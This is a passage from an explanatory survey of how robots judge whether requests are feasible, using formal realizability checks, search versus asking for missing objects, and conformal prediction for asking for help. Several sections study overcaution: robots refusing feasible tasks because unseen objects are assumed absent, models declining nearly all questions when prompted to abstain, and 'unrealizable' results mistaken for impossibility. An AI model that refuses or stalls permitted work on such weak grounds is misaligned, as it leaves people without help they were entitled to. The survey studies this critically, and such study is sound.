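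Boteanu and colleagues simplified the method to produce only "again and again" assumptions, which are easier to turn into yes-or-no questions. But the wording of their question doesn't quite match the logic. A block that *remains* within reach is there all the time, while the formula only requires it to be there repeatedly. Someone who plans to borrow the block for a minute might truthfully answer no and cause the robot to drop a task it could have done.

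### What the tabletop tests measured

Boteanu and colleagues designed two tasks for Baxter, a two-armed research robot. In the first, the robot sorted red and blue cubes into bins that someone could cover with a lid at any time. In the second, it stacked one coloured cube on another, and could pick up a cube only if nothing was on top of it. The researchers made videos of a simulated robot doing these tasks in 16 environments and asked people online to type instructions that would produce the same behaviour. They selected 39 instructions for sorting and 21 for stacking from the replies.

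When trained and tested on all 60 instructions together, the grounding model fully recovered the meaning of 42, 25 for sorting and 17 for stacking. Separate models for each task recovered 28 of the 39 sorting instructions and 19 of the 21 stacking instructions. So even with a model for each task and only a few cubes and bins, the models' interpretations of more than a fifth of the instructions were incomplete or wrong before the formal check began. The models were apparently tested on the same instructions they were trained on, so new phrasing would probably cause more errors.

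These results cover only grounding. The full question-and-answer process is a good idea, but there is very little evidence so far that it works. Although the researchers installed it on the robot with speech recognition, they report no figures on how often people understood the questions or whether their answers led to a finished task.

### Language models as repairers

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose new skills when one of a robot's assumptions fails during a task. In the paper's example, a factory robot carries a cup between tables. It assumes that the cup can become empty only on a table, and it must never bring an empty cup into a certain area. Halfway there, the cup becomes empty. Given a plain description of the workspace, the task and the failure, the language model proposes a new skill, such as driving back the way the robot came to return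 the cup and wait for a refill. A synthesis program then checks whether the specification is realizable with the new skill. If it isn't, the program uses the counter-strategy to write feedback for the language model, which then makes another proposal.

Meng and colleagues demonstrated this on 12 cases of failed assumptions. They turned to language models because their earlier, purely formal method could not handle large numbers of states. It seems right to have the language model make suggestions and the formal check test them, since a bad suggestion fails the check and requires another attempt. The check still depends on an accurate model of the workspace.

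*Natural Synthesis* (2026) has large reasoning models write the controllers themselves, in a hardware description language. A separate program tests each controller against the formula and returns any errors. The benchmark has 1,586 specifications from a 2025 synthesis competition, which lists 458 as realizable, 419 as unrealizable and the rest as undecided. The researchers removed comments and names that might have given away the answer. According to the paper's title, the models outperform dedicated synthesis tools. For a robot that might refuse a request, the separate check matters more than the speed, because a language model's opinion that a task is impossible is weak grounds for refusing it, while a program can verify a counter-strategy.

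### If the user confirms something false

A person who answers "yes" to the robot's question may be guessing. Meng and colleagues point out that if any assumption fails while the robot is running, the guarantee no longer holds. The harm depends on the kind of assumption that fails.

If the user wrongly promises that someone will keep opening the lab door, the robot waits outside but doesn't break its rule. Conner and colleagues explain that, in the synthesis tool they use, the robot must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys the rules assumed for it, even if an event assumed to happen again and again stops happening. Since Boteanu and colleagues' robot asks only about assumptions of this kind, a mistaken yes should mostly waste time. The wait could be long, because no finite wait disproves that the door will eventually open, so a robot in a real building would need a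 time limit.

Assumptions that something will *never* happen are riskier. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) describes a factory robot that fetches parts from a station. Its task is unrealizable if the station can become occupied when the robot is within two grid squares of it. Assuming that this never happens would make the task formally realizable, but if a user confirmed the assumption and was wrong, the robot might have no safe move left.

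Added assumptions can also make a task look possible for the wrong reason. If the lab robot can lock the door, it can win the game by locking it, because that violates the assumption that the door keeps opening and the robot no longer has to enter. Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the example of a robot that must visit the porch and must never be on the porch. With an added assumption that a whistle both sounds and doesn't sound, synthesis "succeeds" and produces a controller that does nothing. Their program warns the user about such controllers.

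Conner and colleagues found a subtler version in specifications for robots whose skills can fail and need retrying. They compared ways of writing the retries into the specification, on tasks ranging from a coffee maker to a small drone. Some of the resulting strategies were realizable but could enter loops from which the robot could not reach the goal. The researchers therefore check every strategy for dead ends before it runs on a robot. This seems a sensible precaution for any robot that adds assumptions based only on what a user says.

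### How bad is the worst case?

The opposite error is to treat "unrealizable" as "impossible". The fire-fighting robot fails only if a fire and a person alternate in exact time with its movements. In another of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples, a robot may not pass through a region while it senses a person, and its task is unrealizable because someone could stay in the region forever. A robot that refused every task of this kind would be of little use in a building with people.

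A realizability check does not account for how likely each environment behavior is. It treats a door that never opens the same as one that opens every morning, unless someone writes the difference into the assumptions. An unrealizable result is therefore a reason to look at the door or ask about it, and only rarely a reason to refuse.

Sometimes a specification is unrealizable because its designer made a mistake. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that adding a feature to a toy forklift often made its specification unrealizable, in many cases because the designers had forgotten to include alternatives in a safety rule. They sometimes found it very difficult to find the cause, and their tools for exploring counter-strategies did not handle the larger specifications well. If experts struggle to diagnose a toy forklift's specification, someone at home is unlikely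 to manage it with a household robot.

### A correct answer about the wrong formula

All of these checks test the formula, which can differ from what the person meant if the translation is faulty. GR(1) makes one such mismatch easy to introduce because its goals must come true repeatedly. In Boteanu and colleagues' system, "pick up the blue cube" becomes a goal of picking up the cube repeatedly, although the person presumably wants it done once. The robot may then need a guarantee from the person that the cube will keep reappearing, which the person never expected to have to give.

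Lignos and colleagues avoid this for commands such as "go to the hallway" by adding a memory that switches on at the first visit and stays on. The goal requires the memory to be on again and again, so one visit is enough. The same change could make the lab task realizable. If the person wants a single visit and the robot is standing at an open door, the robot can go straight in, with no assumption about whether the door will be open later. If the robot reads the request as a standing order to keep returning, the task is unrealizable.

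An unsatisfiable result can misrepresent what the person meant if the rule has an unstated exception. If "never enter the lab" was meant to apply only while an experiment is running, whether the robot can fetch the samples depends on when the experiments finish.

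## Should the robot look for missing information or ask for it?

A robot can sometimes find out whether a request is possible by looking around. CLARA, the system by Park and colleagues, works from a list of the objects in the scene. They acknowledge that when their robot needs an object it hasn't seen yet, it treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user. But in a kitchen with shut cupboards, "heat the soup in a plastic bowl" is not ambiguous, and the robot only has to open the cupboards to look for a bowl.

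### "Not seen" and "not there"

Under a *closed-world assumption*, anything missing from the robot's list does not exist, whereas under an *open-world assumption* it may or may not exist. The closed-world assumption works when the list is complete, such as the contents of a parts tray. In a home, a robot using it would treat an unopened cupboard as empty. If the robot sees only a metal bowl, it will conclude that heating the soup conflicts with the microwave rule, even if there is a plastic bowl behind the nearest door. It may then refuse needlessly, which Derner rates as four times as bad as asking a needless question.

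The benchmark by Yeke and colleagues builds in the closed-world assumption, because it judges what is present from a single photograph.

A robot that assumes that what it hasn't seen isn't there can also miss a real danger. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an elderly user who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry. Similarly, a robot carrying a knife round a corner could run into someone if it assumes that people it can't see aren't there.

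A sensible compromise is for the robot to record which places it has inspected as well as which objects it has found. It can then treat the contents of the inspected places as known and everything else as unknown.

### Three cupboards

Suppose a metal bowl is on the counter, any bowl will do, and the kitchen has three shut cupboards. From experience of similar kitchens, the robot puts the chance of a microwave-safe bowl at 0.2 for each cupboard, or 0.6 in total, and the chance that there is none at 0.4. (To keep the sums simple, assume there is at most one such bowl.)

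If the first cupboard is empty, the remaining possibilities have a total probability of 0.8, and those with a bowl account for 0.4. The chance that there is a bowl is therefore 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. After a second empty cupboard, it is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. After a third, it is 0, provided the robot never overlooks a bowl.

If the robot misses a bowl one time in ten when a bowl is there, each cupboard that looks empty still has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0. After three such cupboards, the chance that there is a bowl is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13.

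| Cupboards searched without success | Chance of a bowl, perfect detection | Chance of a bowl, one in ten missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 |

Searching all three cupboards again would reduce the 0.13 to about 0.015, but only if the robot's mistakes are independent. If the bowl is behind a stack of plates, the robot will probably miss it again from the same angle, so it should move the plates.

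The starting estimate also matters. If the robot had been 90% sure that the kitchen contained a suitable bowl, the same three unsuccessful searches would leave it about 47% sure. Failing to find a bowl would then be weak evidence of a genuine conflict.

### How well do robots establish that something is missing?

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether navigation software can tell when an object is not in the room where the user says it is. They took instructions that send a robot to an object in 3D scans of real buildings, and had a language model replace each object with a plausible one that wasn't in the room. A vision model then checked every panoramic view of the room to confirm the new object was absent. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The test in unfamiliar buildings has 1,436 instructions, half of which name a missing object.

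The software has to reach the room, search it and decide whether the object is there. Su and colleagues' system, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to find the room and a language model to search it. ROAM reached the right room and correctly decided whether the object was there in 41.4% of cases with GPT-4o and 37.6% with the older GPT-3.5. DUET, an existing navigator to which they added a "not found" option, did so in 33.8%.

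The GPT-4o version also travelled more than twice as far inside the room as the GPT-3.5 version, so it scored slightly lower on the benchmark's main measure, 5.6% against 6.1%. The score rises as the robot sees more of the room but falls if its search is longer or shorter than a reference route. For a robot that is about to refuse a request, the extra accuracy may well justify a longer search.

ROAM with GPT-3.5 sometimes wrongly reported that an object was missing, and 55.7% of these errors occurred because it had failed to reach the right room. Another 31% came from trouble recognizing the object, and 13.3% from poor exploration. So a robot should check where it is, and how much of the place it has seen, before it reports that there is no bowl in the kitchen.

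The benchmark doesn't cover shut cupboards because the software can only move between viewpoints, not open anything. It also ends each run at "not found". Su and colleagues leave looking elsewhere or asking for future work, although a person who wants "the plate in the kitchen" may be just as happy with the plate in the lounge.

### When is a question cheaper than another cupboard?

The person may already know where the bowls are. Suppose that opening a cupboard takes one unit of effort, asking a question takes *A* units, including the interruption, and the person knows the answer. If the robot never overlooks a bowl, searching until it finds one or runs out of cupboards takes 2.4 units on average. Asking first takes an average of *A* + 0.6 units, because the robot then opens one cupboard if there is a bowl and none if there isn't. Asking first therefore takes less effort if *A* is below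 1.8.

The answer can save less searching with each empty cupboard the robot finds. After one empty cupboard, the question is worth asking only if it costs less than 1.25, and after two, only if it costs less than 0.67. With these costs, the robot should either ask at the start or not ask at all.

This assumes the person's answer is right. Su and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which people trying to recall where an item was got the location wrong about one time in seven. If the person doesn't know, the robot has interrupted them and still has three cupboards to search.

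A different pattern appears when the robot may search the same place repeatedly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model software agents that can search old records for a missing detail or ask the person who knows it. Let *p* be the probability that the detail is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

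q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

In one of their examples, *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so the chance of success falls from 0.30 on the first search to 0.21 on the second and 0.14 on the third. The penalty is 0.1 for each search and 1 for each period of delay, and the person is available half the time. If the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

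Failed searches are a reason to ask here, because the person always has the missing detail and the records may not. In the kitchen, there is less reason to ask after failed searches, because the robot already has its answer once it has found three cupboards empty.

Wang and colleagues also found that asking sooner can be better when the agent has other work to do. A robot could ask about the bowl, fetch the soup while it waits, and withdraw the question if it comes across a bowl first. They assume that the agent knows all the probabilities and that every answer is correct, which is optimistic for a household robot.

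If the robot does search, it should consider distance as well as likelihood. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) ranks views by the probability of finding the object divided by the effort of getting there and looking. A nearby cupboard with a 0.2 chance and an effort of 1 ranks above a distant one with a 0.3 chance and an effort of 3. Because the effort changes as the robot moves, the robot recalculates the ranking after every look. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) applies similar estimates to flexible requests. Asked for an egg, a desk lamp or a saltshaker, its robot looks for whichever it expects to find with the least effort.

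A robot can sometimes find missing information better with other sensors than with its camera. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that drops objects because its grip is weak, the object is heavy or the surface is slippery. A classifier using force and gripper readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time, while no classifier using images exceeded 55%. Six vision-language models (language models that also take images) did no better from camera frames than always guessing the most common cause. Four of the six beat that baseline when given the force readings as text.

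When Pathak and Krishna let the models choose between acting and asking, the models asked about as often even when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Pathak and Krishna recommend calculating when to ask from measured accuracy and stated penalties, which therefore seems safer than leaving the choice to the model.

### What only the person can supply

A robot can't learn by searching the room whether "the bowl" meant the metal one, which mug someone would like today, or whether the owner meant a rule to have exceptions. Past behaviour may offer clues, but if there are none, the robot should ask without searching first.

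Wu and colleagues show that a robot that searches instead of asking can do more work and still miss its target. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and as many that it can answer. In one example, a user asks about a pillow without saying which, and the robot wanders around the house. In tests of an exploring robot, such questions lowered its rate of reaching the target from 77% to 61% and raised the average number of camera frames it processed from 36 to 51. CLARA makes the opposite mistake when it asks about an object it could have looked for.

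AbstainEQA also includes questions about personal taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful, and questions that require physical action, such as what is inside a closed box. The robot in the test should decline the questions about taste because they call for a subjective judgment, and those requiring action because it can't open anything. A robot with arms could open the box, but it would still have to ask the person about the painting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models available in 2025, declined 15% of the questions about taste and 61% of those requiring action. Across all five categories, it declined 43%, while humans declined 91%.

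Telling the software to watch for unanswerable questions did not help it distinguish them from answerable ones. With detailed instructions, one exploring system declined 99% of the unanswerable questions, up from 27%, but only half of the questions it declined were unanswerable. Half of the questions in the test were unanswerable, so the system was declining almost every question.

### Looking first, then asking a better question

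Even when a robot has to ask a question, looking first can narrow it. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes MIEL, a system that handles requests such as "Bring me that", even when the speaker is behind the robot. The robot locates the voice with a microphone array and turns to see where the person is pointing. It combines that direction with the wording of the request and a map of known objects to find the five most likely targets. GPT-4o then picks one or, if it can't, asks a single question.

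In a room laid out like a home, with 114 mapped objects, MIEL identified the right object for 48 of 90 requests (53%), compared with 36% when it didn't ask a question. When the speaker was out of view and MIEL asked a question but didn't locate the voice, it succeeded 32% of the time. Asking helped most when the request was just "Bring me that", raising success from 13% to 37%. A person in the robot's place identified the right object 86% of the time without asking a question and 98% with one.

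Oyama and colleagues attribute part of the gap to GPT-4o's poor questions, since it kept asking what the object was used for. The map can also go out of date when someone moves an object. The robot may then treat the object as absent because it checked the new location before the move.

In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot that starts with a map of the tables and cabinets but no list of the objects on or in them. When sent to the dining table for snacks, the robot has to look before it can offer a choice. It finds bread and two doughnuts, then asks which the user would like. The trained system completed 56.9% of simulated tasks that required such conversations, and a physical robot completed 78.3% of 60 household trials. However, the simulated user only wants objects that are present, so these conversations don't test whether the robot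 can recognize that something is missing.

Other projects also train or program agents to limit their questions:

- *ESearch-R1* (2025) uses trial and reward to train an agent that can drive somewhere at a high cost, ask at a cost to the user's attention, or consult its memory almost for free.
- *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) has an agent fetch a particular object in an unfamiliar home with as few questions as possible.
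- *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets a high cost for interrupting someone again right after a question, then gradually lowers it.

### When looking breaks a rule

Opening a cupboard is an action, so it has to obey the safety constraints. Suppose the third cupboard holds cleaning chemicals and the robot is not allowed to open it. After the robot finds the first two cupboards empty, there is still a 1/3 chance that the bowl is in the third. But the robot couldn't take it out, so as long as the robot has to act alone, the conflict is genuine whether or not the bowl is there. The robot should explain this and ask whether the person could check the cupboard.

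Sometimes a rule forbids the robot from looking for missing information but may still allow the task. For example, a robot delivering towels may be barred from the bathroom while someone is inside. If it can't see whether anyone is there without opening the door, it should knock.

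## How does conformal prediction decide when a robot asks for help?

When a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and both a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot has to guess or ask. People will soon tire of a robot that asks at the slightest doubt, but if it is to ask only when it is very unsure, someone has to decide how unsure it must be.

A language model can score each possible next step, but models are often confident and wrong. Conformal prediction therefore sets a cut-off based on the scores the model gave to the right answers in earlier cases. The options that reach the cut-off form a *prediction set*. In KnowNo, the method by Ren and colleagues, the robot acts if the set contains one option and asks for help if it contains several.

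### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives the language model a description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the options A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score.

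Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long correct step can score lower than a short wrong one. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in simulation, the robot asked for help in 32% of tasks in the easiest group, compared with 18% using letters. In the group whose options varied most in length, it asked every time, compared with 79% using letters. Adjusting the sentence scores for length did not help.

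### Setting the cut-off

To choose the cut-off, the designers need calibration examples, which are scenes and instructions for which someone has marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each example *i*, the *nonconformity score* measures how little credit the model gave to the right option:

κᵢ = 1 − (the model's score for the right option in example *i*)

Let *N* be the number of examples and ε the failure rate that the user will accept. The program sorts the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

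⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". Call this value q̂. In a new case, the prediction set contains every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, the cut-off's position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. The cut-off is therefore the 341st highest score that the model gave to a right answer, which is also the 60th lowest. At least 341 of the 400 right answers score at or above it.

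The same should hold for a new case if it comes from the same source as the examples and is independent of them. If the program ranked all 401 nonconformity scores together, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position. The chance that it lands among the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. This is the *coverage* guarantee:

P(the prediction set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε

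The coverage guarantee holds even when the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives low scores to many right answers, which lowers the cut-off and lets more options into the prediction set, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM 2-L, with GPT-3.5, the replacement favoured the letters D and E over A and B. The prediction sets still met the 85% coverage target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of the tasks instead of 67%.

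### The two bowls

Ren and colleagues give these scores for the request about the microwave:

| Possible next step | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 |

The cut-off is 0.21, so q̂ is 0.79. Two options survive, and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person says the plastic one, and the robot goes ahead. (Whether it should have offered the metal bowl at all is a separate problem.)

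A robot that always took the top option would also have chosen the plastic bowl, but by a margin of only 0.03. If the scores for the two bowls had been 0.75 and 0.12, only the plastic one would have stayed in the set, and the robot would have acted without asking. If no option had reached 0.21, the set would have been empty, and KnowNo would have asked for help.

### From coverage to finished tasks

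When KnowNo asks for help, the person picks the right option from the set. If the right option is "an option not listed here", the person tells the robot what to do instead. If the set leaves out the right option, the person stops the robot.

If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out, and if the set contains others too, the person chooses. The robot can therefore choose the wrong step only if the right option is missing from the set. Since that happens at most 15% of the time, the robot should complete at least 85% of its tasks.

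This reasoning assumes the person always answers correctly. Suppose a robot asks in 67% of its tasks and people pick the wrong option one time in twenty. The mistakes would lower its success rate by about three percentage points, so a robot that just met its target would miss it. Ren and colleagues leave human error for future work.

They also assume that the robot can carry out the step it chooses and that the text describes the scene correctly. If a plastic bowl is in a closed cupboard, the description won't mention it, and the model probably won't list a step that uses it. The right answer is then "an option not listed here", but the person marking the examples would have to know about the cupboard to choose it. Conformal prediction measures how well the model's scores match the marked answers, and can't correct wrong ones.

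The coverage guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions. A robot that put all five options in every set would have perfect coverage but ask every time. Ren and colleagues point out that if the model's scores are true probabilities, their method gives the smallest possible sets on average. But smaller sets don't necessarily mean fewer questions. A set of one option and a set of three have the same average size as two sets of two, but the first pair leads to one question and the second to two.

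### Tasks with several steps

A separate 85% guarantee for each step would not be enough for a longer task. In a three-step task with independent errors, all three prediction sets would contain the right option only about 61% of the time.

KnowNo instead treats the whole task as one calibration example and gives it the score of its lowest-scoring right step. For example, if the right steps scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the task scores 0.3. The program calculates the cut-off from these task scores and applies it at every step of a new task. If the lowest-scoring right step reaches the cut-off, so do all the others. At least 85% of tasks will therefore have the right option in every set.

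Using the lowest of several scores makes the cut-off lower, because that score tends to be lower than a typical one. More options then pass the cut-off at each step, so the robot asks for help more often.

Some steps have more than one acceptable option. If someone asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite may do. In such cases, Ren and colleagues calibrate with the acceptable option that scored highest, so the guarantee covers only that option. In a task with several steps, they list the options in order of score and ask the person to pick the first acceptable one. If the person picks a lower one, the robot could end up in a sequence of steps that the guarantee doesn't cover.

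### What KnowNo achieved with 2023 models

In simulation, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm move coloured blocks and bowls around a table, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot asked for help in 18% of tasks where the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69% of tasks with vague positions, such as "next to", and in 79% of tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks".

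Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several simpler methods. One, Simple Set, ranks the options by score and adds them to the set until their total passes the target. This works only if the scores are true probabilities. Another prompted the model to list the possible answers itself, and succeeded only 35% of the time in the tasks with vague positions. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. At some success rates, it also cut requests for help by up to 24% compared with Simple Set.

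Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on physical robots. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. In a sorting task, an arm placed three toy foods on plates according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to plan correctly as often as KnowNo so that they could compare how much help each method needed.

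| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | never |

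The plans met their targets in both tasks, but the kitchen robot finished only 76% of its tasks, mainly because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The 85% guarantee applied only to the plans, so it did not mean that 85% of the dishes would end up in the right place.

The robots also asked for help often, but many of the instructions were ambiguous by design, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. In another test, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions and asked for help 92% of the time. Current models are much stronger than PaLM 2-L and might need less help, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would ask today.

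### Retrieving explanations before scoring

A robot can also ask for help when the request is clear, or ask about the wrong things. How often it asks doesn't reveal either mistake. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a soda. If the prediction set contains a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the case counts as a success under KnowNo if the person wanted any one of the three.

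In this method, the language model reasons about a request before it scores the options. The method uses a library of 400 tasks. For each task, the model lists possible steps, a person marks the valid ones, and the model then explains why they are valid. Because the model sees the right answers before it writes the explanations, it is less likely to store bad reasoning. When a new request arrives, the program retrieves the three tasks with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The model writes a similar explanation for the new request and then scores the options. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off as before.

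Liang and colleagues also added more requests that involve a danger to the kitchen tasks. In some, only one option is safe, such as "place the tray in the oven" when a metal tray and a plastic tray are on the counter. In others, safety rules out an option but leaves more than one, such as a request to bake cookies when a glass tray and a metal tray are safe but a plastic one is not. A few requests are dangerous however the robot interprets them, such as "put the metal bowl in the microwave".

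The following results are for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 tasks from this mixture, with a target of 85%:

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning with a cut-off | Introspective planning without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains what the person wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asks although the request is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
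| Wrong or overconfident when it doesn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

With the explanations, the robot asked about far fewer clear requests. But the version without a cut-off, in which the model lists the options it predicts are valid, did even better on every measure except the total number of questions. That version has no guarantee, so its success rate on these 200 tasks doesn't set a minimum for other tasks. Liang and colleagues describe the gap between the two versions as a limitation of their approach.

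The last row matters most for a robot holding a metal bowl. KnowNo met its overall target almost exactly, yet more than a third of its unassisted decisions were wrong or overconfident. This is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over all tasks, including those in which the person chooses. If a robot acts without asking in 22.5% of tasks and is allowed to fail in 15% of all tasks, as many as two thirds of its unassisted actions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, so designers who care about those actions should measure them separately.

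### Limiting the questions as well as the failures

KnowNo lets a user choose the success rate but not the number of questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which can limit both how often the robot fails and how often it asks for help. For instance, a user might accept failures in at most 15% of tasks and questions in at most 30%.

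RCIP starts with what the person might want. In one example, a robot sorts objects into three bins after the person has shown it a few objects that belong in each. The robot has to work out from these that the bins are for vegetables, children's toys and orange things. A toy crab is easy to place, but a carrot could be a vegetable or an orange thing. The robot scores the possible intentions, keeps those above a threshold and plans the best action for each. If "vegetables" and "produce" lead to the same bin, they count as one action. The robot asks for help only if the remaining actions differ. If no actions remain, it stops and the task counts as a failure.

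RCIP chooses the threshold by trying many settings on calibration examples. Each setting combines a threshold with adjustable features of the model, such as its *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads its scores. For each setting, RCIP tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the user's limit, and keeps only the settings for which it can reject that hypothesis.

Suppose the limit on failures is 15% and a setting fails in 40 of 400 examples. If its true failure rate were 15%, 40 or fewer failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so the program can reject the hypothesis that the true rate is 15% or higher and keep the setting. If the setting fails in 55 examples, its observed rate is 13.75%, which is still under the limit. But a setting with a true rate of 15% would produce 55 or fewer failures about one time in four, so the evidence is too weak to reject the hypothesis.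 When the program tries many settings, it has to make the test stricter because some would otherwise pass by chance.

A setting must pass such a test for every limit. If no setting does, the user has to accept more failures or more questions, or find a better model. Finding this out during calibration seems much better than using a robot that exceeds one of its limits unnoticed.

Lidard and colleagues report that RCIP reduced human help by 5% to 30% compared with other methods in experiments with simulated and physical robots.

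### Training the model to leave fewer options

KnowNo, introspective planning and RCIP all leave the language model unchanged and choose the cut-off afterwards. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of the task, so that fewer options pass the cut-off.

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the right action a high score. CoFineLLM adds a penalty if the right action and a wrong one both reach the cut-off. Let *p* be the score of the highest-scoring wrong action and δ the cut-off, which is 1 − q̂ in KnowNo's notation. The penalty is then

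- *p* − δ, if the right action reaches the cut-off and *p* is above it
- 0 otherwise

With the scores from the microwave example, the metal bowl would add a penalty of 0.41 − 0.21 = 0.20. This penalty disappears once training lowers the bowl's score to the cut-off. If the right action scores below the cut-off, the penalty is zero, so the model first learns to find the right action and then to exclude the others. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the sudden switch at the cut-off, because training needs gradual changes. The cut-off shifts as the model learns, so the program recalculates it regularly.

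Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a simulated grid of rooms and coloured objects. The model could take six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, and was given missions such as "pick up the yellow ball". With a target of 95%, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM lowered it to 9.7%. The model completed 41.2% of missions without help after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.8% after CoFineLLM. Both fine-tuned versions had the right actions in their sets for 98.7% of missions.

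Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning. The extra benefit also shrank as the target became stricter:

| Target | Steps needing help, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps needing help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At a 96% target, the difference is barely worth the extra effort, though people would want a target that strict for a robot working near a stove.

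The missions specify exactly which objects to use, so the model asks for help because it is uncertain how to carry them out, not because the instruction is ambiguous. When a person says "the bowl" and could mean either of two bowls, a good prediction set should keep both. The experiments don't show whether CoFineLLM's penalty would remove options that the robot ought to ask about.

### An average over which cases?

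All of these guarantees are averages over cases like those used for calibration. Suppose 10% of the calibration tasks involve a safety rule. A robot could get all of them wrong and still meet an 85% target if it got 95% of the others right.

When Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on safety-critical requests alone, its sets contained what the person wanted in 83% of cases, close to the target of 85%. However, 64% of the sets also contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% in the mixed tasks. This can happen because coverage only requires the set to include the right option, whatever else it contains. A designer who wants a guarantee for dangerous requests should calibrate on them separately, and will need enough examples of each kind of request.

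An average can also hide a mistake that always affects the same person. Ren and colleagues describe a kitchen with a top and a middle drawer, where someone says "put the soda in the drawer". The model favoured the top drawer so strongly that only that option remained, and the robot acted without asking. The person happened to mean the top drawer, so this counted as a success in the test. In a home where the sodas go in the middle drawer, the robot could put them in the top drawer every day without asking, even if it usually succeeded in other homes.

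True coverage also depends partly on which calibration examples happen to be drawn. With a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would give true coverage below 81% if each set has 400 examples, or below about 73% if each has 50. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating to a higher target. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with 400 examples, a designer has to calibrate for about 89%, which makes the robot ask more questions.

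Such adjustments don't help if the new cases come from a different source than the examples. A new kitchen may have objects that the examples didn't include, and a new owner may use "bowl" for what the last one called a dish. The new score's position among the old ones is then no longer random, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

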